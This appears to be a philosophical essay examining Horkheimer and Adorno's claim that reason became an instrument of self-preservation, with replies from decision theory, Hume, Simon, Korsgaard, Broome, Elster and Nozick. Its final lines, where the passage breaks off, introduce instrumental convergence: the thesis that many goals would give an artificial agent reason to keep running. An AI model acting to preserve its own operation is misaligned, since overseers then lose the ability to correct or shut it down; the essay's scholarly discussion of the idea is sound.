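The first step is the view that Horkheimer later described in *Eclipse of Reason*. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* illustrates it with Immanuel Kant and the Marquis de Sade. Kant tried to derive the duty of mutual respect from reason alone. Horkheimer and Adorno think that he failed, and that he ended up treating the moral law as a fact that people find in themselves. That gives someone who doesn't find it no reason to obey. In Sade's novels, Justine finds it and suffers for it, while her sister Juliette does not and prospers as a criminal. Juliette believes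 in science and rejects whatever nobody can prove. She advises a would-be murderer to think the plan over for several days, consider all its consequences, and weigh them as soberly as if discovery were certain. The advice is excellent, but nothing in it counts against the murder. Horkheimer and Adorno write that reason is "the organ of calculation, of planning", and is neutral about what people plan.

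### Why self-preservation?

If reason is neutral towards ends, it should also be neutral towards self-preservation, so the second step does not follow from the first. Juliette is a counterexample. She is careful not to get caught, but she lives for the pleasure of defying everything that other people hold sacred, not for survival. Horkheimer and Adorno partly concede the point when they write that even self-preservation "has a bad conscience", since it is only one natural drive among others.

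Their case for the second step therefore has to rest on how people live together. In a society where everyone must fend for himself, a person can neglect his religion or his talent for drawing and live much as before, but if he neglects his livelihood he is ruined. In *The End of Reason*, Horkheimer says that people use reason to bend society to their interests if they are strong enough, and to adapt themselves to it if they are not. Both groups learn to judge any plan by whether it will help them survive. In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno find this principle in Spinoza's statement that "the endeavor of preserving oneself is the first and only basis of virtue", which they call the true maxim of all Western civilization, on which people could agree whatever their religion or philosophy. This is a little unfair to Spinoza, who thought that a person preserves himself best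 by understanding the world, and that anyone who does so will want the same good for others.

This social argument supports a weaker claim than the second step makes. It shows that every plan has to provide for survival, but not that survival is the only thing anyone wants. A composer has to sell enough music to pay her rent, but she may still love music, and that gives her an end by which to judge that self-preservation has gone too far when earning the rent leaves her no time to compose. Horkheimer himself describes people who put another end first. Under the Nazi race laws, couples risked the concentration camp for an attachment that preserved neither them nor their community, and he compares them to Romeo and Juliet.

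Horkheimer also stretches the idea of self-preservation a long way. He argues that a landowner who dies in battle for his country may be preserving himself, because the state he defends guarantees that his property will pass to his heirs, and something of him survives in that property. A labourer with nothing to leave has no such reason to fight, so the state has to force him. The contrast is shrewd, but if dying can count as self-preservation, it is hard to say what would not, and the claim that everyone pursues self-preservation risks becoming true by definition.

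So the argument still needs to explain how a test that every plan must pass could drive out the ends people had before. Horkheimer and Adorno look for the explanation in what self-preservation makes people do.

### Domination and the Sirens

"Domination" translates *Herrschaft*, the rule of a master over those who serve him. Horkheimer and Adorno use it to mean control that disregards what a person or thing is or wants, except where that is useful to the one in control. Their model for the domination of nature is Francis Bacon, who wanted knowledge that would let people command nature. They say an enlightened person knows things as a dictator knows his subjects, only so far as he can manipulate them. This exaggerates, since astronomers know a lot about stars they cannot manipulate, but it does describe the kind of knowledge that governments and firms are most willing to pay for.

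The domination of nature leads to the domination of people because work such as draining a marsh takes many people, and in the societies Horkheimer and Adorno discuss, a few people planned such work and made others do it. Horkheimer and Adorno do not deny that a village could also drain a marsh by agreement. They blame the workers' obedience on the conditions under which those people work.

All three kinds of control appear in one scene from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures everyone who hears it to their death. He plugs his rowers' ears with wax and tells them to row as hard as they can. Then he has himself tied to the mast, so that he can listen without being able to go to the Sirens. When he hears the song, he signals to the men to release him. They know only that the song is dangerous, and they leave him tied up.

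Horkheimer and Adorno read the scene as an allegory of class society. The rowers are like workers, who have to concentrate on their work and ignore everything else, so they never find out that the song is beautiful. Odysseus is a landowner and can listen because others row for him. The song may move him, as a concert may move a listener to tears, but he has arranged matters so that nothing he hears can change what he does.

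The reading is brilliant, but the scene does not show a reversal of means and ends. Odysseus wants to reach Ithaca both before and after he hears the Sirens. In Homer, the crew untie him as soon as the Sirens are out of earshot. He gives up his freedom to move for a while and then has no further use for the ropes, which is why decision theorists often use the same scene as an example of good planning.

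Two of Odysseus's other adventures serve the argument better. When the Cyclops Polyphemus traps him in a cave, Odysseus says that his name is Nobody. After Odysseus blinds him, the giant tells his neighbours that "Nobody" is responsible, and they go away. Odysseus saves his life by denying that he is anyone, which Horkheimer and Adorno take as a small model of what self-preservation does to the self. In the land of the Lotus-eaters, some of his men eat a fruit that makes them forget their home, and he drags them weeping back to the ships. Horkheimer and Adorno do not oppose self-denial as such, and here they take his side. The men's bliss is a stupor, they say, and real happiness comes from overcoming suffering. They regret only that he has to use force.

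Horkheimer and Adorno object to self-denial that leaves people worse off. They claim that everyone who renounces something gives away more of their life than they get back. This is false as it stands, since a woman who gives up smoking may gain ten years. But they add that they are describing a badly organized society, in which the person who makes the sacrifice is often not the one who benefits. A mill hand who trains himself to ignore boredom for twelve hours a day gets a wage, but the owner gets most of what the training is worth.

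### How control becomes the end

A few pages into the Odysseus chapter, Horkheimer and Adorno describe "the enthronement of the means as the end" and argue that "self-preservation destroys the very thing which is to be preserved". To master their impulses, people have to treat them as something foreign and forget that they are part of nature, creatures who get hungry, afraid and happy. But wealth, knowledge and social progress are good only for such creatures. People who have forgotten what they are can still produce these things very well, but they can no longer say what they are for.

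Suppose a man works seventy hours a week so that his family can live well. He misses them, but this makes him work badly, so he trains himself not to miss them. At sixty he has enough money to stop, but he no longer wants to go home. He never decided that work was better than his family. He suppressed the desire that would have led him to stop, and the habit of working remained. Weber had attributed a similar change among merchants to declining religious faith and pressure from competitors. Horkheimer and Adorno add an account of what might happen inside the person, which explains how self-preservation could drive out other ends.

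In *The End of Reason*, Horkheimer gives a different explanation, based on economic history. A shopkeeper who hoped to leave his shop to his son had a reason to think of his life as a whole, to remember what he had learned and to plan decades ahead. Horkheimer believed that large monopolies were eliminating this kind of owner. An employee of a giant trust had no secure property and no long-term prospects, so he lived from one order to the next and aimed only to avoid ruin from moment to moment. Horkheimer writes that self-preservation "has lost its 'self'", because such a person still works hard to survive but has less and less of a continuous self to preserve.

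The two explanations differ on how much security would help. If the second is right, secure jobs and pensions would reduce the problem a good deal. Many more people in Western Europe and North America had both in the decades after 1945, but they planned for their old age and their children much as the shopkeeper had. If the first is right, security would not help much, because the man with the seventy-hour week already has plenty of it.

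The chapter on Juliette suggests a third way in which organization can replace its purpose. In Sade's orgies, everyone has an assigned position and nobody is idle. Horkheimer and Adorno compare them to a modern sports team, in which each player has a role and a substitute waits on the bench. The participants seem to care less about pleasure than about pursuing it efficiently. Horkheimer and Adorno think people admire efficiency because it is the one quality they can still praise without defending an end.

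### Identity thinking

To control many things at once, people have to ignore the differences between them. Horkheimer and Adorno contrast a sacrificed hind with a laboratory rabbit. In Greek legend, the hind died on the altar in place of Agamemnon's daughter, and those present regarded that particular animal as sacred. The rabbit is only a specimen, and any other rabbit would do as well. Money has the same effect on goods, since prices make a coat and a sack of flour comparable.

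In *Negative Dialectics* (1966), Adorno discussed this habit at length as identity thinking, which means treating a thing as nothing more than an instance of the concept applied to it. He knew that nobody can think without concepts, but he objected to the assumption that a concept leaves nothing out. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* has a good example in insurance. To set a premium, an actuary rightly considers how many policyholders will die this year, but not which ones. It would become identity thinking if she came to believe that there is nothing more to a death than its effect on the company's liabilities.

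This helps explain why people might not notice that a means had replaced an end. If hospital managers measure care by the number of patients treated each day, they can forget about the patients' fears without ever deciding that fear doesn't matter. The explanation is weaker than Adorno sometimes suggests, because managers can also see those fears when they walk through a ward, and most of them have been patients themselves.

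### What sort of evidence would the argument need?

Horkheimer and Adorno make a historical claim, that Western societies lost sight of their ends as they gained control over nature. Testing it would require roughly dating the loss, comparing societies that gained control at different speeds, and looking for any that gained control and kept their ends. They do none of this, and instead interpret a few books, from Homer through Bacon to Sade, and add their observations of America in the 1930s and 1940s. The *Odyssey* is good evidence that a Greek poet could imagine a man who lived by cunning and self-denial, but we can learn very little from it about what drove European history for the next two and a half thousand years.

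Their chronology is also awkward. They call Odysseus the prototype of the bourgeois individual, yet the philosopher Axel Honneth (2026) recalls in *The Normative Individuality of the Other* that they always maintained that only the liberal phase of capitalism had produced people with some maturity and autonomy. If so, control over nature grew both while such people were emerging and while they were disappearing, so it cannot by itself explain both changes. Horkheimer's theory of monopoly can explain them because it identifies something that changed in between. That theory probably accounts for more of their expectation than their reading of Homer does. It is also easier to refute, and the decades after the war provided evidence against it. In their 1969 preface, Horkheimer and Adorno replied that the trend had been "interrupted but not terminated", but they did not say how long an interruption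 would have to last before they gave the theory up.

The story of the man with the seventy-hour week relies on the psychological claim that people who control their desires for long enough lose the ability to feel them. Testing this would require following people over many years to see whether the most disciplined end up enjoying less. Horkheimer and Adorno instead offer observations about fear and injury. Horkheimer describes men released from Nazi camps who had adopted their jailers' jargon and insisted that they had not been treated so badly. In a sketch at the end of the book, he and Adorno call stupidity a scar that forms where something has blocked a child's early attempts to explore. These remarks are plausible, but they concern what people suffer under threat. A girl who makes herself practise the violin every morning is also controlling her impulses, and she will probably get more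 pleasure from music than if she had stayed in bed.

The remaining claim, that self-preservation destroys what it preserves, is partly conceptual. The person doing the controlling is also the person being controlled, so anyone who suppressed every impulse would have nobody left to benefit. But this is true only of the extreme case. A man who masters his craving for drink suppresses one part of himself and saves the rest. The conceptual argument does show that survival cannot sensibly be all that a person wants, because a life needs to contain something that makes it worth continuing. Whether real people drift towards the extreme is a question for psychology and history, and Horkheimer and Adorno offer only thin evidence that they do.

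### Does the argument refute itself?

Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt, made the best-known objection to the book in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He accused his teachers of a performative contradiction, in which the act of saying something contradicts what is said, as when someone announces "I am mute." As Henry Pickford sets out the argument in the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory's *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025), Horkheimer and Adorno assert that every use of reason aims at power and not at truth, but in asserting this they are using reason to get at the truth.

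Pickford points out that the argument works only if power and truth exclude each other. They often don't. A general who wants to conquer a province needs an accurate map of it, and his motives do not make the map wrong. Even if all reasoning served power, some of its conclusions could still be true, including the conclusion that all reasoning serves power.

It is also doubtful that Horkheimer and Adorno hold the view in question. In their preface, they tie freedom to enlightenment thinking and promise a better concept of enlightenment, free of its entanglement in domination. This does not settle the matter, because they admit that they assume the link with freedom without proving it, and authors can contradict their own prefaces. A reader who takes literally the first chapter's sentences "Enlightenment is totalitarian" and "Power and knowledge are synonymous" will side with Habermas.

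But the same chapter also contains an argument for the opposite view. Rulers control people with language, weapons and machines, which work only if many people learn to use them. A clerk who has learned to read orders can also read a pamphlet against the people who give them. So reason never belongs only to those in power, and Horkheimer and Adorno expressly deny that the slide into domination is inevitable. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends this reading against Habermas, and treats the union of reason and domination as something that came about and could end. On this reading, the blunter sentences are best taken as exaggerations, which would fit the book's remark that only exaggeration is true.

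Other defenders don't read the book as an argument. In a 2000 essay that Pickford discusses, Honneth proposed that Horkheimer and Adorno wanted to make familiar facts look strange, so that readers would see their society as sick. Freyenhagen (2024), in *Why Professor Habermas would fail a class on "Dialectic of Enlightenment"*, describes the book as a kind of self-therapy for people who complacently regard modernity as the peak of moral progress. Freyenhagen (2026), in *Enlightening*, adds that critics have mostly debated the book's theses and neglected the voice it is written in. These readings avoid the contradiction, but a new way of seeing society can't serve as a premise in an argument, though it may well change a reader's life. Honneth admitted that on his account it is unclear what kind of truth the book can claim, since it doesn't prove that society is really the way it makes society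 look.

Pickford tries to recover something more definite using Aristotle's distinction between processes that finish and activities that are complete at every moment. Losing weight is a process, which ends when the weight is lost. Being healthy is an activity, because eating well and exercising are part of being healthy, not steps towards a day when health will be finished. Pickford suggests that the book is meant more to change how its readers reason than to add to their beliefs. The distinction also helps with the reversal of means and ends, although Pickford does not apply it there. A woman who takes up running for her health and comes to love it has turned a means into an end, and nobody would call this a disaster. The seventy-hour week is different because the work has displaced the purpose it was meant to serve.

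Habermas's charge does not apply to the seven steps, because none of them implies that reason cannot reach the truth. A related difficulty is that Horkheimer and Adorno think the reversal is bad, which is a judgment about ends. If they reached it by reasoning, then reason can judge ends after all. They could accept this, since they never said that the modern view of reason was right. In his 1946 lecture, Horkheimer said that reason can recover only if it can explain how it became a mere instrument of self-preservation. He was relying on a kind of reason that he thought had almost disappeared.

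### Did Nazism complete the Enlightenment or reject it?

A natural objection is that Horkheimer and Adorno blamed the Enlightenment for a movement that opposed it. The National Socialists burned books, despised liberalism and preached a religion of blood and soil.

They reply in part that the Nazis' myths were themselves a product of calculation. Fascist admirers of early Greece disliked Homer because they found him too rational and too close to the world of traders, and looked back to an older age of sacrifice. Horkheimer and Adorno answer that sacrifice was already a kind of trade, in which people offered the gods a certain number of oxen and expected favours in return. In their view, modern propagandists used such myths as advertising.

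They also argue that the Enlightenment had cleared the way for this by discrediting every obligation that nobody could prove. Rulers could then invent whichever new obligations suited them, and citizens who could not prove that they should love their neighbour could not show that this duty was any better founded than a duty to the race. *The End of Reason* adds an economic cause. When there were many small firms, each had to come to terms with the others, which kept them fairly decent. The great monopolies had no need to compromise, and Horkheimer compares their rule to a protection racket, in which gangsters both guard and rob their clients.

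These replies show how a regime could preach unreason and still run its railways, and how the decline of older beliefs might have weakened resistance to it, but they do not show that enlightenment leads to fascism. Britain and the United States had at least as much science and industry as Germany, and their philosophers had done as much to undermine traditional obligations, but neither became a dictatorship. Horkheimer and Adorno saw related tendencies in American films and radio. Even if they were right, they would still have to explain why Germany built Auschwitz and the United States built nothing like it.

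The Nazis are also a poor example of self-preservation. They drove out physicists they could have used and started a war that destroyed their own state. Horkheimer might say his theory predicts this, since he wrote that fascism "is Reason revealing itself as unreason". But the physicists had to leave because the Nazis considered them Jewish, and the regime held to its racial doctrine even when this harmed it. In Weber's terms, that looks more like value rationality than like a means that has lost its end. The regime had an end of its own, which its engineers served efficiently. That fits what Horkheimer and Adorno wrote about the neutrality of reason, but it is rather weak evidence that control had become an end in itself.

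## What do decision theorists reply?

In decision theory, an agent can calculate perfectly in pursuit of any end, including its own destruction. A decision theorist would therefore not be surprised that the Nazi regime could run its railways well and still ruin itself for a racial doctrine. She agrees with Horkheimer and Adorno that such calculation does not judge ends, but she denies that this is a fault or that calculation leads to self-preservation.

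### What the utility theorem proves

Her main evidence is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, the year Horkheimer gave his lectures at Columbia. They added the proof to the second edition in 1947, the year *Eclipse of Reason* was published.

The theorem is about preferences between gambles. As the LessWrong article *VNM Theorem* explains, an outcome by itself counts as a gamble, and so does any assignment of probabilities to a finite number of gambles. In the version most people now use, there are four axioms, which an agent satisfies if:

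1. given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them (completeness);
2. whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity);
3. whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B (continuity);
4. whenever she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the rest of the gamble is identical (independence).

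Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such an agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the zero and the size of the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The couples who risked the concentration camp to stay together, whom Horkheimer compared to Romeo and Juliet, are a good test. Suppose a woman in Berlin can keep seeing her lover in secret or part from him and be safe. Give staying together undetected a utility of 1 and the camp a utility of 0. If she finds parting exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of staying together undetected and a 70 per cent chance of the camp, then parting has a utility of 0.3. She should stay with him if she thinks their chance of escaping detection is above 30 per cent. A more cautious woman might insist on 95 per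 cent. Both can satisfy all four axioms, and the theorem gives no reason to call either less rational.

The number 0.3 summarises which risks the woman would take. It does not measure how much happiness she is trying to produce, and she need never have calculated it. The theorem also does not prove that anyone satisfies the axioms or ought to. Some decision theorists defend the axioms by arguing that a trader could get people who violate them to pay money and receive nothing in return, but that is a separate argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the theory gives "a minimal account of rationality" and sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

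Economists are partly to blame for the idea that decision theory is a theory of selfishness. Many of them believe both that reason only finds means to ends and that a rational person maximises the satisfaction of her own desires. Korsgaard (1999), a Kantian philosopher, argued in *The Myth of Egoism* that these two beliefs are inconsistent. She observed that the principle of taking the means to one's ends "says nothing whatever about what our ends should be". So it cannot require anyone to aim at maximum satisfaction, or to prefer that maximum to some particular thing she wants.

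An economist might answer that the maximum consists of ends a person already has, so it is not a further end. Korsgaard replied that a maximum does not contain all its parts. If giving up drink would make a man's life more satisfying overall, he must sacrifice his desire for drink to reach the maximum, and he can ask why he should. Saying that he doesn't "really" want the drink doesn't help. Korsgaard thought the idea that people's real desires all accord with their happiness was "not only false but hilarious". A woman who picks up a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, doesn't really want to drink what is in the glass, but an addict who knows what heroin is does want it.

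Her argument also counts against Horkheimer. Like the economists, he inferred that people who have stopped judging ends will have only their own advantage left to pursue, though unlike them he deplored the result.

### Hume and Simon on reason as a servant

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had seen this two centuries earlier. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that a man does not go against reason if he prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Readers tend to forget his next example, in which a man no more goes against reason by choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness. Hume added that it is not irrational for a person to prefer what she admits is her lesser good to her greater. He therefore thought that reason supports self-interest no more than it supports any other passion.

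Hume's first argument is that reasoning alone doesn't move people to act. A merchant can work out by reasoning what he owes or which road leads to the market, but this won't affect what he does unless he already cares about paying his debts or getting to the market. Hume's second argument is that something can be contrary to reason only if it represents the world falsely. A belief can do this, but he held that a passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false. We can call a passion unreasonable only when it depends on a mistaken belief, as a fear of ghosts does.

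The first argument is better, though it leaves open whether a person might come to care about something by thinking about it. The second depends on a disputed view of desire. Someone who wants revenge usually sees it as deserved, and she may be wrong about that. Hume would say that any mistake lies in a judgment that accompanies her desire. The two sides then disagree about whether judgments of desert can be true, as Horkheimer and Russell did.

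Hume was not alarmed by his conclusion, because he thought morality rests on people's natural sympathy for each other. Horkheimer had watched propagandists manipulate people's sympathies and trusted those sympathies less. But this is a disagreement about how reliable human feelings are, and a believer in objective reason also has to hope that people will feel moved by what reason discovers.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, defended a similar view in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). In a passage quoted in Smus's notes on the book, Simon calls reason "wholly instrumental" and says that it can't tell us where to go. He compared it to a gun for hire. He argued on logical grounds that every conclusion needs premises, and that a conclusion about what to do needs at least one premise about what is worth doing. Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024) opens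 with Simon's statement that reason "goes to work only after it has been supplied with" premises, which include both values and facts.

Simon's mention of facts creates a problem for his argument. Pure logic can't tell us how far away the moon is either, because we have to start from observations, yet nobody concludes that reason has no bearing on astronomy. Astronomers correct bad observations by comparing them with others. Simon's logical point would still be true if people could correct their values in a similar way, so it can't show that reason merely serves our values. He would also need to argue that nothing plays the part for values that observation plays for facts.

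Simon used *Mein Kampf* as an example. Much of what is wrong with the book is factual, and a careful reader can refute it. But Simon also thought that it had succeeded because it appealed to passions many Germans already felt, and he did not expect a refutation to remove those. He would have agreed with Horkheimer that reason alone could not have stopped Hitler's supporters. He did not think reason had ever had that power, and he thought that knowing its limits helped anyone planning institutions. Horkheimer had himself conceded that reason never really directed society, so the two seem to disagree here about little except tone.

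### Does consistency demand too much or too little?

The philosopher David Gauthier read expected utility theory as only telling people how to reach their ends. If that is right, its axioms should follow from the idea of taking effective means. The statistician Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases where the probabilities are unknown, is closer to treating it as a formal account of consistent preference. Jean Hampton argued that the theory is not purely instrumental. In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), she also argued that we can't understand instrumental reasons without appealing to some objective authority.

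The case for the first of these claims is easiest to see in an example the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, which involves two choices. In the first, people can take a million dollars for certain or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. In the second, they can take an 11 per cent chance of one million or a 10 per cent chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people take the chance of five million.

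No expected-utility maximiser can make both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Taking the certain million means that

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Taking the chance of five million in the other case means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

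These choices contradict each other and break the independence axiom, because the two problems differ only in the prize that comes with an 89 per cent chance, and within each problem that prize is the same whichever option you take.

Yet it is hard to say which of their ends these people are failing to pursue. They want money, and they are unwilling to give up a certainty for a slightly better gamble. The instruction to take effective means to one's ends does not settle how much risk to accept for a larger prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this kind of risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with goods that people cannot compare, infinite values and imprecise probabilities. Defenders of independence need grounds other than efficiency, so Hampton seems right that the theory contains more than instrumental reason.

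Decision theorists may give the standard reply that getting nothing when you could have had a million for certain is a worse outcome than getting nothing in a gamble you would probably have lost anyway. If we describe these as two different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears. John Broome, a philosopher and former economist, thought this solution was too easy.

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, distinguished extreme from moderate followers of Hume. Both hold that no single preference can be irrational, but only moderate Humeans, who include most decision theorists, hold that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

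Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he picks the mountains, so his preferences seem circular. Maurice explains that staying at home after refusing the mountains would make him a coward, while staying at home after refusing Rome would not. He therefore has four outcomes to rank, and his order is no longer circular. From best to worst, it is home without cowardice, Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice.

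This is reasonable, but anyone can do the same. If an option counts as a different outcome whenever it appears beside a different alternative, no pattern of actual choices can violate transitivity. To prevent this, we have to say that some differences are too trivial to justify a preference. It would be irrational, for instance, to prefer an apple to a pear when the waiter is standing on the left and a pear to an apple when he is on the right. But a Humean cannot call any preference irrational in itself. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean must either become an extreme one, and accept that rationality puts no limit on what people choose, or stop being a Humean.

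The philosopher James Dreier replied for the moderates that we should ask Maurice whether he cares about having refused the mountains. If he does, he is consistent. If he never noticed the circle, or shrugs when we point it out, he is irrational by his own standards. This test needs no rule about what he may care about, and under it transitivity still rules out some preferences.

 

The drawback of Dreier's answer is that somebody who can only watch Maurice's choices cannot tell which kind of man he is, so for that observer the axiom rules nothing out. Sugden (1991), writing as an economist, made the related complaint that every theory of choice has to postulate some consistent pattern, so if rationality is only consistency, the phrase "rational-choice theory" is a tautology.

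If Broome is right, decision theory already depends on a few judgments about which preferences are reasonable, and Horkheimer was wrong to think that modern calculation had dispensed with them. But these judgments would not have satisfied him, because although they rule out caring about where the waiter stands, they still allow someone to care only about profit.

### Can the means–end principle stand alone?

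Broome's argument concerns consistency. Korsgaard's objection in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) is more basic. She argued that nobody can be required to take the means to her ends unless there are also ends she is required to have.

Her argument assumes that a requirement must be something a person can violate. Suppose a man with toothache wants to keep his teeth but doesn't go to the dentist. If his ends are just whatever he is most strongly moved to pursue, then staying at home shows that his end was comfort all along, and he has pursued it effectively. He can be mistaken about dentistry, but not irrational. To call him irrational, we have to hold him to the end of keeping his teeth even when he no longer feels moved by it, and that requires a reason why he ought to have that end.

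*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) opens with a king who illustrates this difficulty. The king, from Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, wants above all to be obeyed, so he commands his subject to do whatever the subject is already about to do. A principle that nobody could break would have the same sort of authority as his commands.

Humeans can answer that the man may have dropped his plan to save his teeth, or he may still intend to save them, tell his wife so, and keep finding excuses not to go to the dentist. In the second case his intentions conflict, whether or not he ought to care about his teeth. He could resolve the conflict by going to the dentist or by giving up the plan. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John Brunero distinguish whether a person's attitudes fit together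 from whether she has reason to hold any of them. Korsgaard's argument is strong against people who treat these questions as one, but weaker against someone who claims only that the man is incoherent.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, partly agrees with Korsgaard. He accepts that nobody has to take the means to something they merely desire. A man on a diet who wants cake is not irrational if he doesn't look for a bakery. But one can explain this by the fact that he has not decided to eat cake, and even a bad decision can commit him to taking the means.

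One can also accept Korsgaard's objection and draw the opposite conclusion. *Practical Nihilism* describes her argument as an attack on two fronts. Whatever an instrumentalist says against required ends, a nihilist, who believes in no practical requirements at all, can say against instrumentalism. Instrumentalism is therefore unstable. Korsgaard rejects it in favor of required ends because she assumes that nobody can live as a nihilist. If somebody can, her argument is incomplete.

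Hampton's second claim has the same gap. She held that "you ought to take the means to your ends" is a standard with authority over people, so anyone who rejects objective standards as unscientific has to reject this one too. Horkheimer could have used this argument, since it implies that subjective reason contains a small piece of objective reason. But an opponent can consistently reject all objective standards, including this one.

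### Odysseus with numbers

The philosophers considered so far disagree about where an agent's ends get their authority. Horkheimer and Adorno worried at least as much about what happens to those ends while the agent pursues them. Their account of Odysseus at the mast gives us a case we can work through by calculation.

Suppose that before he reaches the Sirens, Odysseus assigns a utility of 5 to hearing their song and 100 to getting home. If he listens unbound, he hears the song and dies, which is worth 5. If he puts wax in his own ears and his rowers', he gets home without hearing it, which is worth 100. If he puts wax only in his rowers' ears and has himself tied to the mast, he gets both, which is worth 105. He should therefore choose the mast if the ropes are certain to hold. If they fail with probability q, the mast is worth 105 − 100q, which is better than the wax only if q is below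 5 per cent.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made this scene famous among decision theorists in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He called what Odysseus does precommitment, which means making one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. Elster thought this was sensible for a person who knows that he will not be perfectly rational, whereas a perfectly rational man could listen and sail on without being tied to the mast.

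During the song, Odysseus wants to go to the Sirens more than he wants to go home. The calculation ignores this and uses the utilities he had beforehand. That seems right, but the axioms don't require it, because they apply to an agent's preferences at one time. We side with his earlier preferences because he returns to them once he is out of earshot and is glad he was tied up.

Horkheimer and Adorno thought that Odysseus keeps himself safe by becoming someone whom beauty cannot affect. Decision theorists can easily include this loss if he foresees it and minds. Suppose he values getting home as a harder man at only 90. The mast is then worth 95, and he should use the wax. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines an outcome so that it "settles everything the agent cares about", which can include what he will become.

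The difficulty comes when he does not foresee the change, or does not care about it until it is too late. For example, the man who ends up working seventy hours a week is first offered two extra hours, which would bring in money worth 6 to him and take away time with his family worth 5, so he accepts. Two more hours would bring in another 6. Time at home is now scarcer, so by his original values losing more of it would be a loss of 8, but he has got used to being away and feels it as 5. He accepts again. Each step was a gain by the values he held when he took it, but by his original values he gained 1 and then lost 2. If he had foreseen this, he would have refused even the first two hours, unless he could bind himself to stop there.

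Now suppose that he is content and tells his colleagues he has lost nothing. That is true on his new utility function but false on his old one. It makes no sense to ask whether his life is worth less to him now than it once was, because the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If we multiplied all his new utilities by ten, they would describe exactly the same preferences. We also can't always side with the earlier self. A boy who hates music may grow up to love it, and few people would say that his piano lessons harmed him because he would have objected at the time.

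So the theory can describe the critic's complaint but cannot settle it. To call the change a loss, we need a standard that belongs to neither the earlier man nor the later one. Elster looked for such a standard in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He argued that we should ask how a person came by his desires. If someone deliberately trains himself to want less, his new desires are his own, but we have reason to distrust desires that shrink, without his noticing, to fit what he can get. This is quite close to Horkheimer and Adorno's worry, and Elster reached it because he found consistency too thin an account of rationality.

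### Two drivers in a lane

All these examples involve a single agent. Joseph Heath, a philosopher in Habermas's tradition who also uses game theory, argued in *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* (2001) that instrumental reason has a further limit when there are several agents.

Two drivers who meet in a narrow lane will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each wants to do whatever the other will do, and each is trying to predict the other. Game theorists call both patterns equilibria, because neither driver could do better by changing course alone. However well the drivers calculate, they can't work out which equilibrium to expect from their preferences and the layout of the lane. Many games have far more than two equilibria.

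Heath argued that people get out of such situations because they share norms, which they treat as reasons to act and not only as forecasts of what others will do. Habermas had contrasted strategic action, in which people try to influence each other to get results, with communicative action, in which they coordinate by reaching an agreement they could defend with reasons. Heath kept much of this contrast but rejected Habermas's attempt to derive it from the nature of speech. He also denied that preferences have to be a fixed starting point, because people ask each other to justify what they want and sometimes change their minds.

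A decision theorist can reply that the drivers may keep left out of habit, without treating it as a norm. This is plausible for driving but less so for keeping promises. She can also reply that if the drivers do care about norms, she can add this to their utilities. That is true, but it would only record the norm, not explain why anyone follows it. Heath's argument is also a problem for Horkheimer and Adorno. If people need shared norms to coordinate at all, a society could never run on instrumental reason alone, and the monopolies and bureaucracies that Horkheimer and Adorno described must have depended on people keeping many of their promises.

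### Must a rational agent want to survive?

The philosopher Robert Nozick came closest to making survival part of rationality. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he observed that every theory of rationality includes instrumental rationality, but he doubted that it was the whole of rationality. He proposed further conditions for goals to be rational. Several concern whether a person's preferences fit with her preferences about those preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but wish that she didn't.

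Another condition is that a rational person prefers that the preconditions for her making any choices hold, unless she has a particular reason not to. Being alive is one of these preconditions, so it would be irrational for her to prefer being dead for no reason, even if that preference were consistent with everything else she wanted.

This is a very weak bias towards survival, because any particular reason can override it. The woman in Berlin has such a reason, and so does a soldier who stays behind to hold a bridge. Nozick's condition is also doubtful in the only cases where it would matter. An agent who wants nothing except to be dead has no clear reason to value the ability to go on choosing. If she also wants other things, she may need to be alive to get them, but then ordinary reasoning about means already gives her a reason to survive, and the condition adds little.

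The four axioms don't require the agent to exist in the outcomes she ranks. A dying man who writes a will has preferences about a world without him, and he can pursue them with great care. So anyone who expects calculating agents to preserve themselves needs a reason besides the calculation itself, such as competitors who will ruin them if they relax, or goals they can reach only by staying alive.

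## What does instrumental convergence claim, and how much of it has been proved?

The thesis of instrumental convergence is that a very wide range of goals would give an artificial agent reason to keep running and to seek a few other things.

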